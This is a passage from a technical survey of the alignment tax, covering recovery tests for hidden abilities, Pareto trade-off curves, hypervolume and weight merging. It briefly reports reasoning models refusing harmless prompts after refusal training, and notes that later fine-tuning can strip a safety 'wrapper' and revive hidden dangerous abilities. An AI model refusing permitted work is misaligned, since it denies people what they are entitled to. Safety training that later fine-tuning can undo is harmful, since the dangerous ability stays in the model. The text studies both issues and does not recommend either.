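This is weaker evidence that the original safety training survived. Refusal is easy to teach, and a model that refused everything would score 100% on a test of only harmful requests. Xie and colleagues' reasoning models refused many harmless prompts after training on ten examples of refusal. Showing that the old training survived would require testing the model on harmless requests and comparing it with a model that never had safety training.

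Zheng and colleagues tried to remedy this by freezing the lower layers, those nearest the input. Freezing seven layers and stopping training early raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while accuracy on the new ones stayed above 99%. The model still could not recall about half of the facts it had retained. Replaying 20% of the old data raised accuracy on the old questions to 77%.

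Part of their argument for freezing comes from a simplified network with linear layers, where each layer adds its result to its input. If training changes each of L layers by at most ε, the output changes by at most

L ε (1 + δ)^(L−1) ‖X⁰‖

Here δ limits the size of the original weights and ‖X⁰‖ is the size of the input. Under this bound, the possible shift is smaller when fewer layers change, so freezing layers could help. The case for freezing the lower layers in particular comes mainly from measurements. After the first 150 steps, training changed these layers in directions nearly perpendicular to the earlier changes.

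Freezing layers can hurt performance when the new task requires new knowledge. In the safety test, freezing six layers cut the share of harmful requests the model answered from 99.8% to 1.2%. But when the team edited facts in another Llama model, freezing six layers lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%. Freezing just one layer after the first round of edits raised it to 70.9%.

### Comparing with a model that never had the ability

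Skills are harder to test this way than separate facts, because they generalize. A few hundred examples may teach a model to translate sentences it has never seen. Quick recovery of a skill therefore means little unless we know how quickly a model without the skill would learn it.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. In one experiment, they trained small language models on simple stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model with no twists in its pretraining data. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist over the last stage of training. The first two rows are for different ways of removing twists.

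| Model | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Filtering and randomization | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Filtering alone had not removed the behavior, so the first model can't be compared fairly with the control. The second model started level with the control and still recovered faster. But the samples seem to have been small. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, and if each figure came from 16 stories, 56% against 31% would be nine stories against five. The training loss is stronger evidence. In the models that had once written twists, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

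In another experiment, Jain and colleagues took a model that could count how often certain letters appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count only one letter. They then retrained it to count another letter it had counted before. The model recovered this ability within 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had included many examples of the fine-tuning letter, and in about 3,000 steps if it had included few. A control model that had never been trained on the recovered letter needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

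They also found that deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to revive the old skill in models fine-tuned with a low learning rate. They conclude that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability and leaves the ability in place. However, combining a higher learning rate with few pretraining examples of the new letter made the old count harder to read from the model's internal states. The conclusion therefore depends on how the developer trains the model, and the experiments used much smaller models and simpler tasks than alignment training does.

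### How training hides facts and sometimes reveals them

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, asked what hides the knowledge and whether training on new data alone can reveal it again. They trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people. For each attribute, such as hometown, the two groups' answers came from separate halves of a list. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's half of each list.

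Recall of the first group's facts fell to 12%, partly recovered although the model saw none of those facts again, and then slowly declined. At the lowest point, the model was choosing answers from the wrong half of the list. It had still retained most of the links between people and answers, because for 86% of the facts it ranked the correct answer above all others in the same half. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the first group's facts only declined slowly.

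A simplified model explains the sudden fall. It represents each question as a vector, or key, with a part μ common to all questions and a part e specific to one:

k = √α μ + √(1−α) e

A weight matrix W turns the key into a hidden state, h = Wk, from which the model reads its answer. Let δ_new be the gradient of a new fact's loss with respect to its hidden state. A training step of size η on that fact changes W by −η δ_new k_newᵀ, so it moves an old fact's hidden state by

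−η (k_new · k_old) δ_new

The specific parts of different keys are almost perpendicular, so the dot product of any two keys is roughly α. If the new answers are all in one half of the list, their gradients share a common direction, and every old hidden state moves the same way. This shift makes answers from that half more likely but barely changes the positions of the old facts relative to one another. If the new answers come from both halves, their gradients largely cancel.

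Recovery depends on normalization, a standard step that rescales every hidden state to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, it leaves less of that length for the part that distinguishes one fact from another. This starts to interfere with learning the new facts individually, so training reduces the shift and the old facts become readable again. Changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the later decline.

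To see whether this happens in a real language model, Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked its recall of 422 facts from pretraining. It recalled 87% of them at the start. They also tried to undo the shift by removing the largest single direction from the change in each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The table gives the percentage of facts recalled.

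| New facts | Step | Old facts | Old facts, direction removed | New facts | New facts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products and their makers | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products and their makers | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing one direction restored many old facts that the model had seemed to forget. It also lowered recall of the new facts, but the edit didn't simply return the model to an earlier point in training. On the product data, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts and 66% of the new ones. When the unedited model had reached 66% on the new facts during training, it recalled 72% of the old ones.

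Continued training brought back some old facts when the new facts were about invented people, but old facts kept disappearing when the new facts were about real products. The team's explanation is that the kind of product hints at the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training never removes it. They note that the two datasets also differ in other ways, and they tested only one pretrained model. If the explanation is right, continued alignment training probably won't restore hidden abilities, because alignment examples often share a style, a format or a tendency to refuse.

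### A protocol for testing a fall in score

These experiments suggest four steps, with the cheapest first:

1. Score both checkpoints in the same way, using several prompts, some with worked examples. Extract answers by exact match and also with a judge that people have checked. If only the best prompt counts, choose it for each checkpoint on separate questions, because picking the luckiest result on the test itself would inflate the score.
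2. Sort the answers into correct, wrong, unreadable and refused, and compare the checkpoints on questions that both of them answered.
3. Retrain a copy of the aligned model on a few old examples that don't overlap with the test. Start with about ten and increase the number, so that the result is a curve and not a single score.
4. Give a control model without the ability the same retraining, and compare how many steps each model needs to reach a given score.

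Psychologists who study memory call the advantage in relearning "savings", and the same idea works here:

savings = 1 − (steps for the aligned model / steps for the control)

Savings of zero would mean that earlier training gave no advantage. In the letter-counting experiment, savings were about one third in the slower case and at least 78% in the faster one. The plot-twist experiment shows why the two models should start from similar scores.

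Finding a control is the hardest part because few developers can afford to pretrain a large model twice. For factual knowledge, they could teach the model some invented facts before alignment and hold back a similar set. After alignment, they would retrain it on a few of the taught facts, then test it on the rest and on the held-back set. The score on the held-back set would show how much guessing and the retraining itself can raise the score. For skills, the best available control may be a smaller model pretrained without the relevant data, though its size may also make it learn more slowly.

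A failed recovery test doesn't prove that the ability is gone, because another prompt or more retraining might have restored it. A successful test can overstate how much of the ability survived if the retraining taught it again.

### Different remedies for hidden and erased abilities

Someone who asks for a translation and gets a topic label is no better off because the model could have translated the sentence under another prompt. To its users, an inaccessible ability is a lost one. That is a good reason to keep reporting the ordinary score, and a recovered score shouldn't replace it. The fall in score can be split into two parts:

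score before − score after = (score before − recovered score) + (recovered score − score after)

The first part estimates what training erased, and the second estimates what it hid. A clearer system prompt, a few worked examples or brief retraining may restore a hidden ability with little effort. If the knowledge is gone, the developer has to teach it to the model again or return to an earlier checkpoint.

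If the score fell because of format errors, the grader needs to be improved, unless customers' software also depends on the format. In that case, the model has a real fault. Excessive refusals require different safety data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) restructures the responses in that data to reduce false refusals, and its models stayed about as safe on four tests with prompts designed to get around safety training.

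The distinction also matters when a developer wants to remove an ability. A low score on questions about making weapons may mean only that the model doesn't answer them by default. Jain and colleagues warn that later fine-tuning on a seemingly unrelated task can remove a safety wrapper by accident. If a dangerous ability returned quickly in a retraining test, that would mean alignment had hidden it without removing it.

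## Trade-off curves between alignment gain and retained capability

A remedy for capability loss has to preserve alignment, whether training hid the capability or erased it, and a forgetting score doesn't measure alignment. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) describes the limiting case, in which a model trained with a learning rate of zero learns nothing and forgets nothing. Lower learning rates, frozen layers and penalties on drift all move a model partway toward that case, so a method that halves forgetting may have done so mainly by reducing how much the model learns.

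Intransigence measures how much alignment a mitigation gives up at a single strength, and the same method can look much better or worse at another. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B to call software tools, using different learning rates and batch sizes. Two settings taught the skill about equally well, but the gentler one scored 9.27 points higher on a set of earlier abilities. It scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test. Choosing the setting with the best tool-use score would have made SFT seem far more destructive than it has to be.

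### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Write each checkpoint as a pair (gain, loss), where gain is the alignment gain and loss is the alignment tax, both measured from the same reference checkpoint. Checkpoint a dominates checkpoint b if

gain(a) ≥ gain(b) and loss(a) ≤ loss(b), with at least one of the two strict.

The Pareto frontier is the set of checkpoints that no other checkpoint dominates. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) gives the same definition for any number of measures.

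To compare methods, researchers train with each at several strengths, plot gain against capability loss, and keep the Pareto-optimal points. The setting that controls strength depends on the method. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) varies the learning rate for full fine-tuning, the size and placement of the adapters for LoRA, and the number of memory slots updated for its own method. Lin and colleagues used this kind of plot to compare ways to reduce forgetting in RLHF.

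Suppose a developer tries two methods at three strengths each and gets these invented results:

| Strength | Method A (gain, loss) | Method B (gain, loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | (10, 1) | (12, 3) |
| Medium | (20, 6) | (22, 5) |
| High | (30, 10) | (26, 9) |

Averaged over the three strengths, the methods tie exactly, with a gain of 20 and a loss of 5.7, but B's point at (22, 5) dominates A's at (20, 6). The five points other than A's (20, 6) are all on the joint frontier.

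Neither method is better at every gain. If straight lines join each method's points, B loses less capability at gains between about 15 and 25, and A loses less outside that range. At a gain of 22, B loses 5 points and A would lose about 6.8. At 26, B loses 9 and A would lose about 8.4. The figures for A are guesses about models that nobody has trained, so a researcher who cares about a particular gain should train more checkpoints near it.

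Another option is to stop every run at the same gain. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained very small models on English to a fixed loss, then on Spanish to the same loss, before comparing how much English the models had forgotten. Lower learning rates in the Spanish stage caused less forgetting but needed more steps. A run that forgets less at the same gain may therefore have needed more computing time, which a plot of gain against capability loss doesn't show.

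Varying the strength of fine-tuning can overturn a conclusion about how two methods compare. Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces that result when each method uses only the learning rate at which it learns best. But when each method was tested at a range of learning rates, full fine-tuning always had a checkpoint that learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

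A method can be on the frontier and still be a poor choice. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the original DirectRefusal data had the largest gain on the three main safety tests, so nothing dominates it. But few developers would choose it over the rewritten version, which scores 3 points lower on safety but about 30 points higher on reasoning. The reference checkpoint, at (0, 0), also stays on the frontier unless some method improves alignment without losing capability.

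Sweeps take a lot of compute, and Joshi and colleagues tested two ways to reduce it. Their full sweep for SFT had 21 settings per task. A search that lowered the learning rate whenever the loss passed 2 points, and raised it otherwise, would have needed only four settings per task. It would have found equally good settings on two of three tasks and one 2.72 points worse on the third. They also found that three tests, one each for knowledge, mathematics and refusals, led to the same choices as their full set of nine. These shortcuts are good for finding one checkpoint to release, but they don't trace the curve needed to compare methods.

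### What a weighted sum leaves out

A developer who has to choose one checkpoint might score each one as

gain − λ × loss

where λ is the number of points of gain that one point of capability is worth. In the invented example, the best checkpoint depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|
| below 1.6 | (30, 10) |
| 1.6 to 3 | (22, 5) |
| 3 to 10 | (10, 1) |
| above 10 | (0, 0), the reference checkpoint |

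Two points on the frontier, (12, 3) and (26, 9), are not the best choice at any value of λ. The point (12, 3) beats (22, 5) only when λ is above 5, but at those values (10, 1) beats both. The point (26, 9) beats (30, 10) only when λ is above 4, but at those values (22, 5) beats both.

Checkpoints with equal weighted scores lie on a straight line, and maximizing the score means moving that line outward until it touches the last checkpoint. That checkpoint is never in a dent in the frontier. For example, the line from (10, 1) to (22, 5) passes through (16, 3), so (12, 3) falls 4 points of gain short of it. According to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), weighted sums can reach every point on a frontier that bulges outward, but only the ends of one that curves inward. *ParetoHqD* (2025) warns that inward-curving frontiers may arise when developers align language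 models to several goals at once.

How much this matters depends on whether the developer can run two models. With two, they could send half of all prompts to (10, 1) and half to (22, 5). The average result would be (16, 3), which is better than (12, 3), so they wouldn't need the point in the dent. But if they must release a single model and keep the loss below 4 points, (12, 3) is the best of the six checkpoints, and they can't find it with any value of λ.

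Setting a limit on loss and maximizing gain within it avoids the problem. Joshi and colleagues tried this as well as an equally weighted sum. They compared SFT with self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own outputs, guided by a copy of itself that has seen the example answer. The new tasks were skills, not alignment goals, but the choice of rule works the same way. The table gives the largest gain within each limit:

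| New task | Method | Loss up to 2 points | Loss up to 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | SFT | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Science questions | Self-distillation | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Bar exam questions | SFT | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Bar exam questions | Self-distillation | 8.6 | 18.5 |

On the bar exam, allowing one more point of loss widened self-distillation's lead from 1.3 points to 11.2. A paper that reported results at only one loss limit could make the methods look nearly equal or very different, depending on the limit.

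Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the loss in this study is an average over nine kinds of ability. A weight of 1 therefore treats a one-point gain in the new skill as equal to a nine-point loss in any single ability.

*Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) explains that a Chebyshev score, which combines both measures into a single number, can select any point on a frontier, depending on the weights. The score is the larger of the two measures' weighted distances from an ideal outcome, so lower is better. With an ideal (gain, loss) of (30, 0) and a weight of 5 on loss, the score is the larger of 30 − gain and 5 × loss. The point (12, 3) scores 18, ahead of (10, 1) at 20 and (22, 5) at 25. With a weight of 0.5 on loss, (26, 9) has the best score.

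### Hypervolume and its reference point

Researchers often want one number to summarize a method's whole curve, and they usually use hypervolume. With two measures, hypervolume is the area containing every (gain, loss) pair that is worse than at least one of the method's checkpoints but better than a reference point, a deliberately bad outcome chosen to bound the area. This reference point is different from the reference checkpoint, which sits at (0, 0).

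With a reference point at gain 0 and loss 10, method A's area is 10 × 9 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 0 = 130. The three terms cover gains from 0 to 10, 10 to 20 and 20 to 30. Moving the reference point changes which method wins:

| Reference loss (gain 0) | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 130 | 138 |
| 12 | 190 | 190 |
| 20 | 430 | 398 |

Each extra point of reference loss adds 30 to A's area and 26 to B's, because those are their largest gains. A distant reference point therefore favors the method with the highest gain, even if that gain comes with a large capability loss. With a close reference point, the checkpoint with the highest gain may not count at all. For example, at a reference loss of 10, A's checkpoint at (30, 10) lies on the boundary and adds nothing.

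*How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (Li, Chen and Yao, 2020) shows a similar reversal and reports that the field has no agreed rule for placing the reference point. A common practice is to take the worst value of each measure on the joint frontier and move beyond it by a tenth of that measure's range. In the example, this puts the reference point at (8, 10.9), where B scores 98 and A scores 78. For people who prefer extreme solutions, the paper suggests moving beyond the worst values by the full range. This puts the reference point at (−10, 19), where A scores 580 and B scores 532.

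The common practice also means that adding a competitor can reverse the order of two methods that haven't changed. Suppose a third method contributes one checkpoint at (32, 19). It is on the joint frontier, since nothing else reaches a gain of 32, so the reference point moves out to (7.8, 20.8). A, which had trailed B, now beats it by about 300 to 280.

A distant reference point also hides real differences, as *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) points out. If a method's only checkpoint has a gain of 10 and the reference loss is 100, halving the method's capability loss from 1 point to 0.5 raises the area only from 990 to 995. Hypervolume is useful for summarizing many experiments if researchers fix the reference point in advance and publish the checkpoints, but it is poor evidence that one method beats another when their curves cross.

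### How a comparison goes wrong

Extra runs can extend a method's measured frontier but cannot shrink it. Feurer and colleagues tuned two kinds of classifier on a credit dataset by trying random settings, and measured precision and recall. For one classifier, hypervolume on the validation data, which they used to choose settings, rose from 0.566 after 50 runs to 0.656 after 500. A researcher who gave a new method 500 runs and the old one 50 could have reported an advantage of that size even if the methods were identical. Joshi and colleagues gave self-distillation twice as many runs as SFT because self-distillation has an extra setting to tune. They disclose this imbalance, which works against their claim that SFT holds up well.

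Some of the improvement from extra runs is luck, so the final scores should come from questions that were not used to choose the checkpoints. In Feurer and colleagues' experiment, the validation hypervolume rose slightly between 200 and 500 runs. On separate test data, some of the chosen models dominated others. Dropping the dominated models gave a hypervolume that rose from 0.627 to 0.638, while assuming that a user ends up with the worst of the chosen models gave one that fell from 0.606 to 0.572. The first calculation is too optimistic, because a user relying on validation scores could have picked one of the dropped models. Joshi and colleagues kept separate test questions for everything except tool use, where 97 questions were too few to split.

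Noise can produce a frontier where no trade-off exists. Suppose a developer trains a model ten times with the same settings, and only random error separates the results. If the errors in gain and loss are independent, the expected number of undominated runs is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9

More gain comes with more loss along any frontier, so these three or so runs will look like a short trade-off curve. They will also look better than the true result, because they are the runs whose errors happened to be favorable.

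*Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (Branke, 2023) shows that noise can make standard summary scores look better. In one example, raising the noise level from 0.01 to 0.2 improved a common score from 12.7 to 7.1, where lower is better, while the true quality of the solutions users would have picked got slightly worse, from 13.0 to 13.4. Averaging the results of several training runs at each setting before identifying the frontier reduces this problem.

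A trade-off curve can overstate alignment gain when a reward model is used to measure it. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports helpfulness and harmlessness scores from the same models that supplied the training signal. Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that as training moves a model further from its starting point, the true reward first rises and then levels off or falls, while the learned reward may keep rising. In their experiments, a fixed "gold" reward model represented true human preferences.

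Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the true gain in a simplified model:

true gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the KL divergence from the starting model, and M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. σ is the spread of true reward across responses, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The ceiling stops rising once K passes log(1 + 2pM).

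This matters for a trade-off curve because capability losses may keep growing past that point. When plotted against the learned reward, later checkpoints appear to lie on the frontier, giving up more capability for more alignment, but earlier checkpoints would dominate them if the curve used the true reward. A partial check is to score the same responses with reward models not used in training. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) did this in *Which Preferences to Train On?* for several methods that trade harmlessness against helpfulness. Their own method stayed ahead, but another that had done well under the original reward models collapsed.

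The loss axis is usually an average across abilities. When some abilities improve while others decline, as happened early in Lin and colleagues' RLHF runs, the plot can show alignment improving with no loss of capability. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, most of the loss came from tests that require the model to write something, such as code, mathematics or a reply to a harmful prompt. Scores on tests with fixed answer options stayed comparatively stable, so adding more of them to the average would flatten the curve.

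Separate plots of alignment gain against each ability are better than a single frontier with an axis for every ability, because each added axis makes it harder for one run to dominate another. With alignment and two abilities, about five of the ten identical runs above would be undominated instead of three. Separate plots are also easier to read and still show which abilities decline as alignment improves.

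### Value Alignment Tax

*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) draws frontiers through the checkpoints of SFT and DPO runs. Its tax measures how closely a model's values shift together when training targets one of them, not the loss of capability that the name suggests.

The model rates actions in everyday scenes on a five-point scale. Each action supports or violates a value, and Chen and Shen group the values into ten broad ones, such as security, tradition and power. For every scene they compute how much each value's score changed after training. The gain is the average change in the target value. R(u, w) is the rank correlation, across scenes, between the changes in values u and w, and the tax for the whole system is

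nVAT = ‖R‖ / √10

where ‖R‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared correlations.

Taken literally, this definition of nVAT can't give a result below 1, because each value's change correlates perfectly with itself. The reported figures lie between about 0.09 and 0.16, so the calculation presumably leaves out these self-correlations. If that is the only difference, an nVAT of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.04 between the changes in two different values. Correlations also don't capture a change that is the same in every scene, however large, and nVAT doesn't distinguish welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. It is undefined for an unchanged model, so the plot has no equivalent of the point (0, 0).

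In the main experiment, Chen and Shen trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to give power less weight. They saved six checkpoints from each run, and these are the ones they mark as undominated within their own method:

| Method | Checkpoint | Gain | nVAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40 | −0.005 | 0.122 |
| DPO | 120 | 0.120 | 0.126 |
| DPO | 240 | 0.125 | 0.131 |
| SFT | 120 | 0.029 | 0.112 |
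| SFT | 280 | −0.013 | 0.099 |

Two of the five checkpoints have a negative gain, meaning that training moved the target value slightly the wrong way. They are on a frontier only because their tax is low. The first DPO checkpoint is not on a joint frontier because SFT's checkpoint 120 dominates it.

The two methods can't be compared at matched gain here because SFT never gets above 0.029, while every DPO checkpoint after the first is above 0.1. DPO attains higher gain in these results, contrary to Chen and Shen's statement that SFT does. Their statement does hold for another target, stimulation, where SFT's checkpoints averaged a gain of 0.253 and DPO's averaged 0.081 at almost the same nVAT. For security, both methods had negative average gains.

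The differences in tax are small too. In Chen and Shen's experiments with prompts, nVAT had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02 when they resampled the scenes. Neighboring points on the frontiers above differ by 0.004 to 0.013, so a different sample of scenes could easily change which checkpoints are undominated. Both runs also used a single learning rate, so the curves show only the effect of training time. It would take a sweep over learning rates to find out whether SFT could match DPO's gain on power, and at what tax.

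## Weight interpolation and a comparison of methods on one trade-off

Drawing a trade-off curve usually takes a separate training run for every point. Weight interpolation, also called model averaging or merging, produces a curve from two checkpoints the developer already has, from before and after alignment. In 2023, Lin and colleagues compared it with the main continual-learning methods for reducing forgetting and found that it gave the best trade-off, but later tests of merging were less favorable.

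### From two checkpoints to a curve

Let θ₀ be the weights before preference training and θ₁ the weights after it. The interpolated model is

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

The formula applies to each weight separately. If a weight was 0.50 before training and 0.60 after it, α = 0.3 gives 0.53. Combining the weights this way makes sense only because the second model started from the first, so a given weight probably has a similar role in both. The result is one ordinary model that takes no more compute to run than either of the two, and the developer can make as many as they want by changing α.

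Averaging weights is different from averaging answers, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. A developer could instead split prompts between the two models, sending a share α to the aligned one. The average results would lie on a straight line from (0, 0) to the aligned model's point. Merging is better than splitting prompts only if its curve shows a better trade-off than this line.

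Whether it does depends on the shape of the loss between the two checkpoints. Let d = θ₁ − θ₀, and suppose the loss ℓ on some task is roughly quadratic along the path, with H as its matrix of second derivatives. Then

ℓ(θ(α)) = (1 − α)ℓ(θ₀) + αℓ(θ₁) − ½α(1 − α) dᵀHd

If the loss curves upward along the line between the checkpoints, dᵀHd is positive and the merged model has a lower loss than splitting prompts between the two checkpoints would give. The advantage is greatest halfway between the checkpoints and grows with the square of the distance between them. But the approximation is reliable only over short distances. If a ridge of high loss separates the checkpoints, the merged model can be worse than both. Researchers call the absence of such a ridge linear mode connectivity.

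### The comparison on OpenLLaMA-3B

Lin and colleagues first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and used the result as their reference checkpoint. They then trained it on the helpfulness and harmlessness data from Bai and colleagues. Their main algorithm was rejection sampling. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best response to each prompt, and the model trained on those. They measured the tax on four question-answering tests that they group as common sense, two reading comprehension tests, and French to English translation.

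The rivals that needed no pretraining data were:

- stopping after 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds
- penalties on the change in the weights
- knowledge distillation, here a penalty on the change in the output probabilities
- LoRA
- a method that averages weights during training

All the methods reduced the alignment tax, but they also reduced the reward. Weight interpolation had a better trade-off frontier than nearly all the others.

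The result is good evidence that a method that needs very little compute can compete with more elaborate ones, but the comparison had two limitations. It favored interpolation because the team tried only three to five strengths of each penalty, whereas they could add any number of points to interpolation's frontier without training again. They also didn't rerun the ten rounds with each penalty in place. Instead, they collected the best responses from an ordinary run and trained the starting checkpoint on them with the penalty added. A penalty applied during the rounds would have changed which responses the model wrote, and might have done better or worse.

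The three kinds of test aren't equally informative either. Judging by the plot scales in Lin and colleagues' published version, translation scores ranged from about 5 to 30 BLEU points, while the common-sense scores all fell within about 1.5 percentage points. Noise could easily change the ranking of methods within such a narrow range. The alignment gain was the score from a reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may overstate the improvement people would have noticed. The fine-tuned model was weak even for its time, scoring below 20 out of 100 on reading comprehension.

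The appendix has two further comparisons. In the first, Lin and colleagues mixed pretraining text into RLHF, in amounts from a quarter to four times the alignment data. This replay beat interpolation on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. The team suggests that the replayed text covered too little of what the model had learned. They put the coverage at 0.01% in the main text but 0.03% in the appendix. With 400 million tokens of alignment data and 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining data, four times the alignment data would be about 0.13% of the pretraining data. Even that is a tiny fraction, so their explanation remains plausible.

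The second comparison was with the KL penalty in PPO. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but interpolation gave a much better trade-off between reward and reading comprehension. The penalties tested ranged only from 0.05 to 0.2, partly because weaker ones made training collapse, and the model would suddenly start refusing to answer or writing incomplete sentences. Interpolation avoids this problem because the developer applies it after a successful run.

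### Feature diversity and the lower layers

To explain why interpolation works, Lin and colleagues analyze a simplified classifier. One model has learned task a and another has learned task b. Each relies on n features of the input, n_o of which they share, and each feature fails with probability p. If the two tasks have the same set of labels, averaging the models half and half raises accuracy by

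F(√2(1 − p)n / √(n + n_o)) − F((1 − p)√n)

F is an increasing function. If the tasks have no labels in common, averaging leaves accuracy unchanged, so this expression is also the difference between the two cases. When the models share no features, the quantity inside the first F is about 1.41 times the quantity inside the second. When they share half, it is 1.15 times as large, and when they share all of them, the two are equal and averaging does not help. Intuitively, a merged model can use both sets of features, and different features are less likely to fail together.

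The proof assumes a single layer that either uses a feature or ignores it, features that are perpendicular to each other, and very little noise. It also assumes the two models were trained separately, whereas an RLHF model starts from the SFT model. Most seriously, averaging never lowers accuracy on either task in this setting, so a half-and-half merge would keep the whole alignment gain with no alignment tax. In the experiments, however, reward falls as the original model's share grows. The proposition may therefore help explain why merging beats the straight line, but it can't explain the trade-off.

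Lower layers represent basic features, such as the meanings of words, which translation and helpful conversation both need. If averaging works because of shared features, averaging the lower layers should help most. To test this, the team split OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into an input part (layers 1 to 8), a middle part (9 to 17) and an output part (18 to 26). They averaged one part at a time and left the other two as they were after RLHF. Averaging the input part improved both reward and reading comprehension. They found the same pattern in models trained with DPO and PPO.

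This fits the explanation but doesn't rule out a simpler one, that RLHF had slightly damaged the lower layers and averaging undid some of the damage. If the simpler explanation is right, restoring the original lower layers completely should work at least as well as averaging, whereas under the first explanation a mixture should beat either set of layers.

### Heterogeneous averaging

Because the layers behaved differently, Lin and colleagues gave each of the three parts its own ratio. Their method, heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), works as follows:

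1. Choose an average ratio α for the whole model.
2. Sample responses from the RLHF model and keep about 2,000 with high rewards.
3. Search for the three ratios that average to α and give those responses the highest probability.

Choosing a separate averaging ratio for each part of the network improved on uniform averaging with all three RLHF algorithms. Splitting the layers into six or nine parts raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension, so more freedom to choose ratios seems to lead to overfitting. The search uses only alignment data, which is an advantage over tuning the ratios on a capability test. An existing method that chose a ratio for each layer using labeled reading comprehension data produced a model that did poorly on common sense.

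They also applied HMA to two released 7-billion-parameter chat models trained with DPO. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 to those of a GPT-4 baseline.

| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 8.10 | 9.32 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Reading (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
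| Common sense (%) | 66.34 | 66.55 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, so moving part of the way back toward the SFT model recovered some capability without reducing alignment. The win-rate gains are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so 1.2 points is about ten prompts and 0.2 points is fewer than two. The results omit the SFT checkpoints, so readers can't calculate what share of the alignment tax HMA removed. They also omit uniform averaging, so readers have to judge the benefit of using separate ratios on these models from the team's other experiments.

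### What a ratio of 0.2 means

Lin and colleagues recommend a ratio of 0.2, which they used for the Zephyr models. In their formula, α is the weight on the model after RLHF. This matches the appendix, where the path starts at the instruction-tuned model and ends at the RLHF model. Taken literally, a ratio of 0.2 means the recommended model is 80% SFT and 20% RLHF.

The results fit the opposite reading better. The paper reports that a ratio of 0.2 reduces the tax without hurting alignment performance, which would be surprising if the model had lost four fifths of its alignment update. In the published version, the plot for ratios of 0.2 to 0.4 covers rewards of 6.6 to 7.0, the top of the range for all methods. The Zephyr scores also fit this reading. Reading comprehension peaked at about 42 as the ratio varied from 0 to 1. HMA scored 38.9, much closer to the DPO model's 37.5 than to that maximum,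 as one would expect of a model that is mostly DPO.

The recommended mixture was probably 20% of the earlier checkpoint and 80% of the aligned one, but neither the formula nor the appendix makes this certain. Anyone reusing these weights should also test the reverse, which takes only one more evaluation.

### Merging once or at every step

A single merge at the end of training had less encouraging results with DPO on newer models. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with a method that merges throughout training in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*. The table gives the scores for both methods, calculated from the changes reported in the paper. The benchmark average covers seven categories, including mathematics, programming and reading. GPT-4 judges responses on MT-Bench, which has a ten-point scale, and on AlpacaEval.

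| Model | Version | Benchmark average | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | Before DPO | 41.8 | 4.37 | 3.99 |
| | After DPO | 41.8 | 4.59 | 4.79 |
| | Merged once | 42.0 | 4.56 | 3.83 |
| | Merged at every step | 42.3 | 4.83 | 4.84 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | Before DPO | 57.3 | 6.97 | 10.71 |
| | After DPO | 58.4 | 7.18 | 11.66 |
| | Merged once | 58.2 | 6.90 | 10.01 |
| | Merged at every step | 59.5 | 7.30 | 11.94 |
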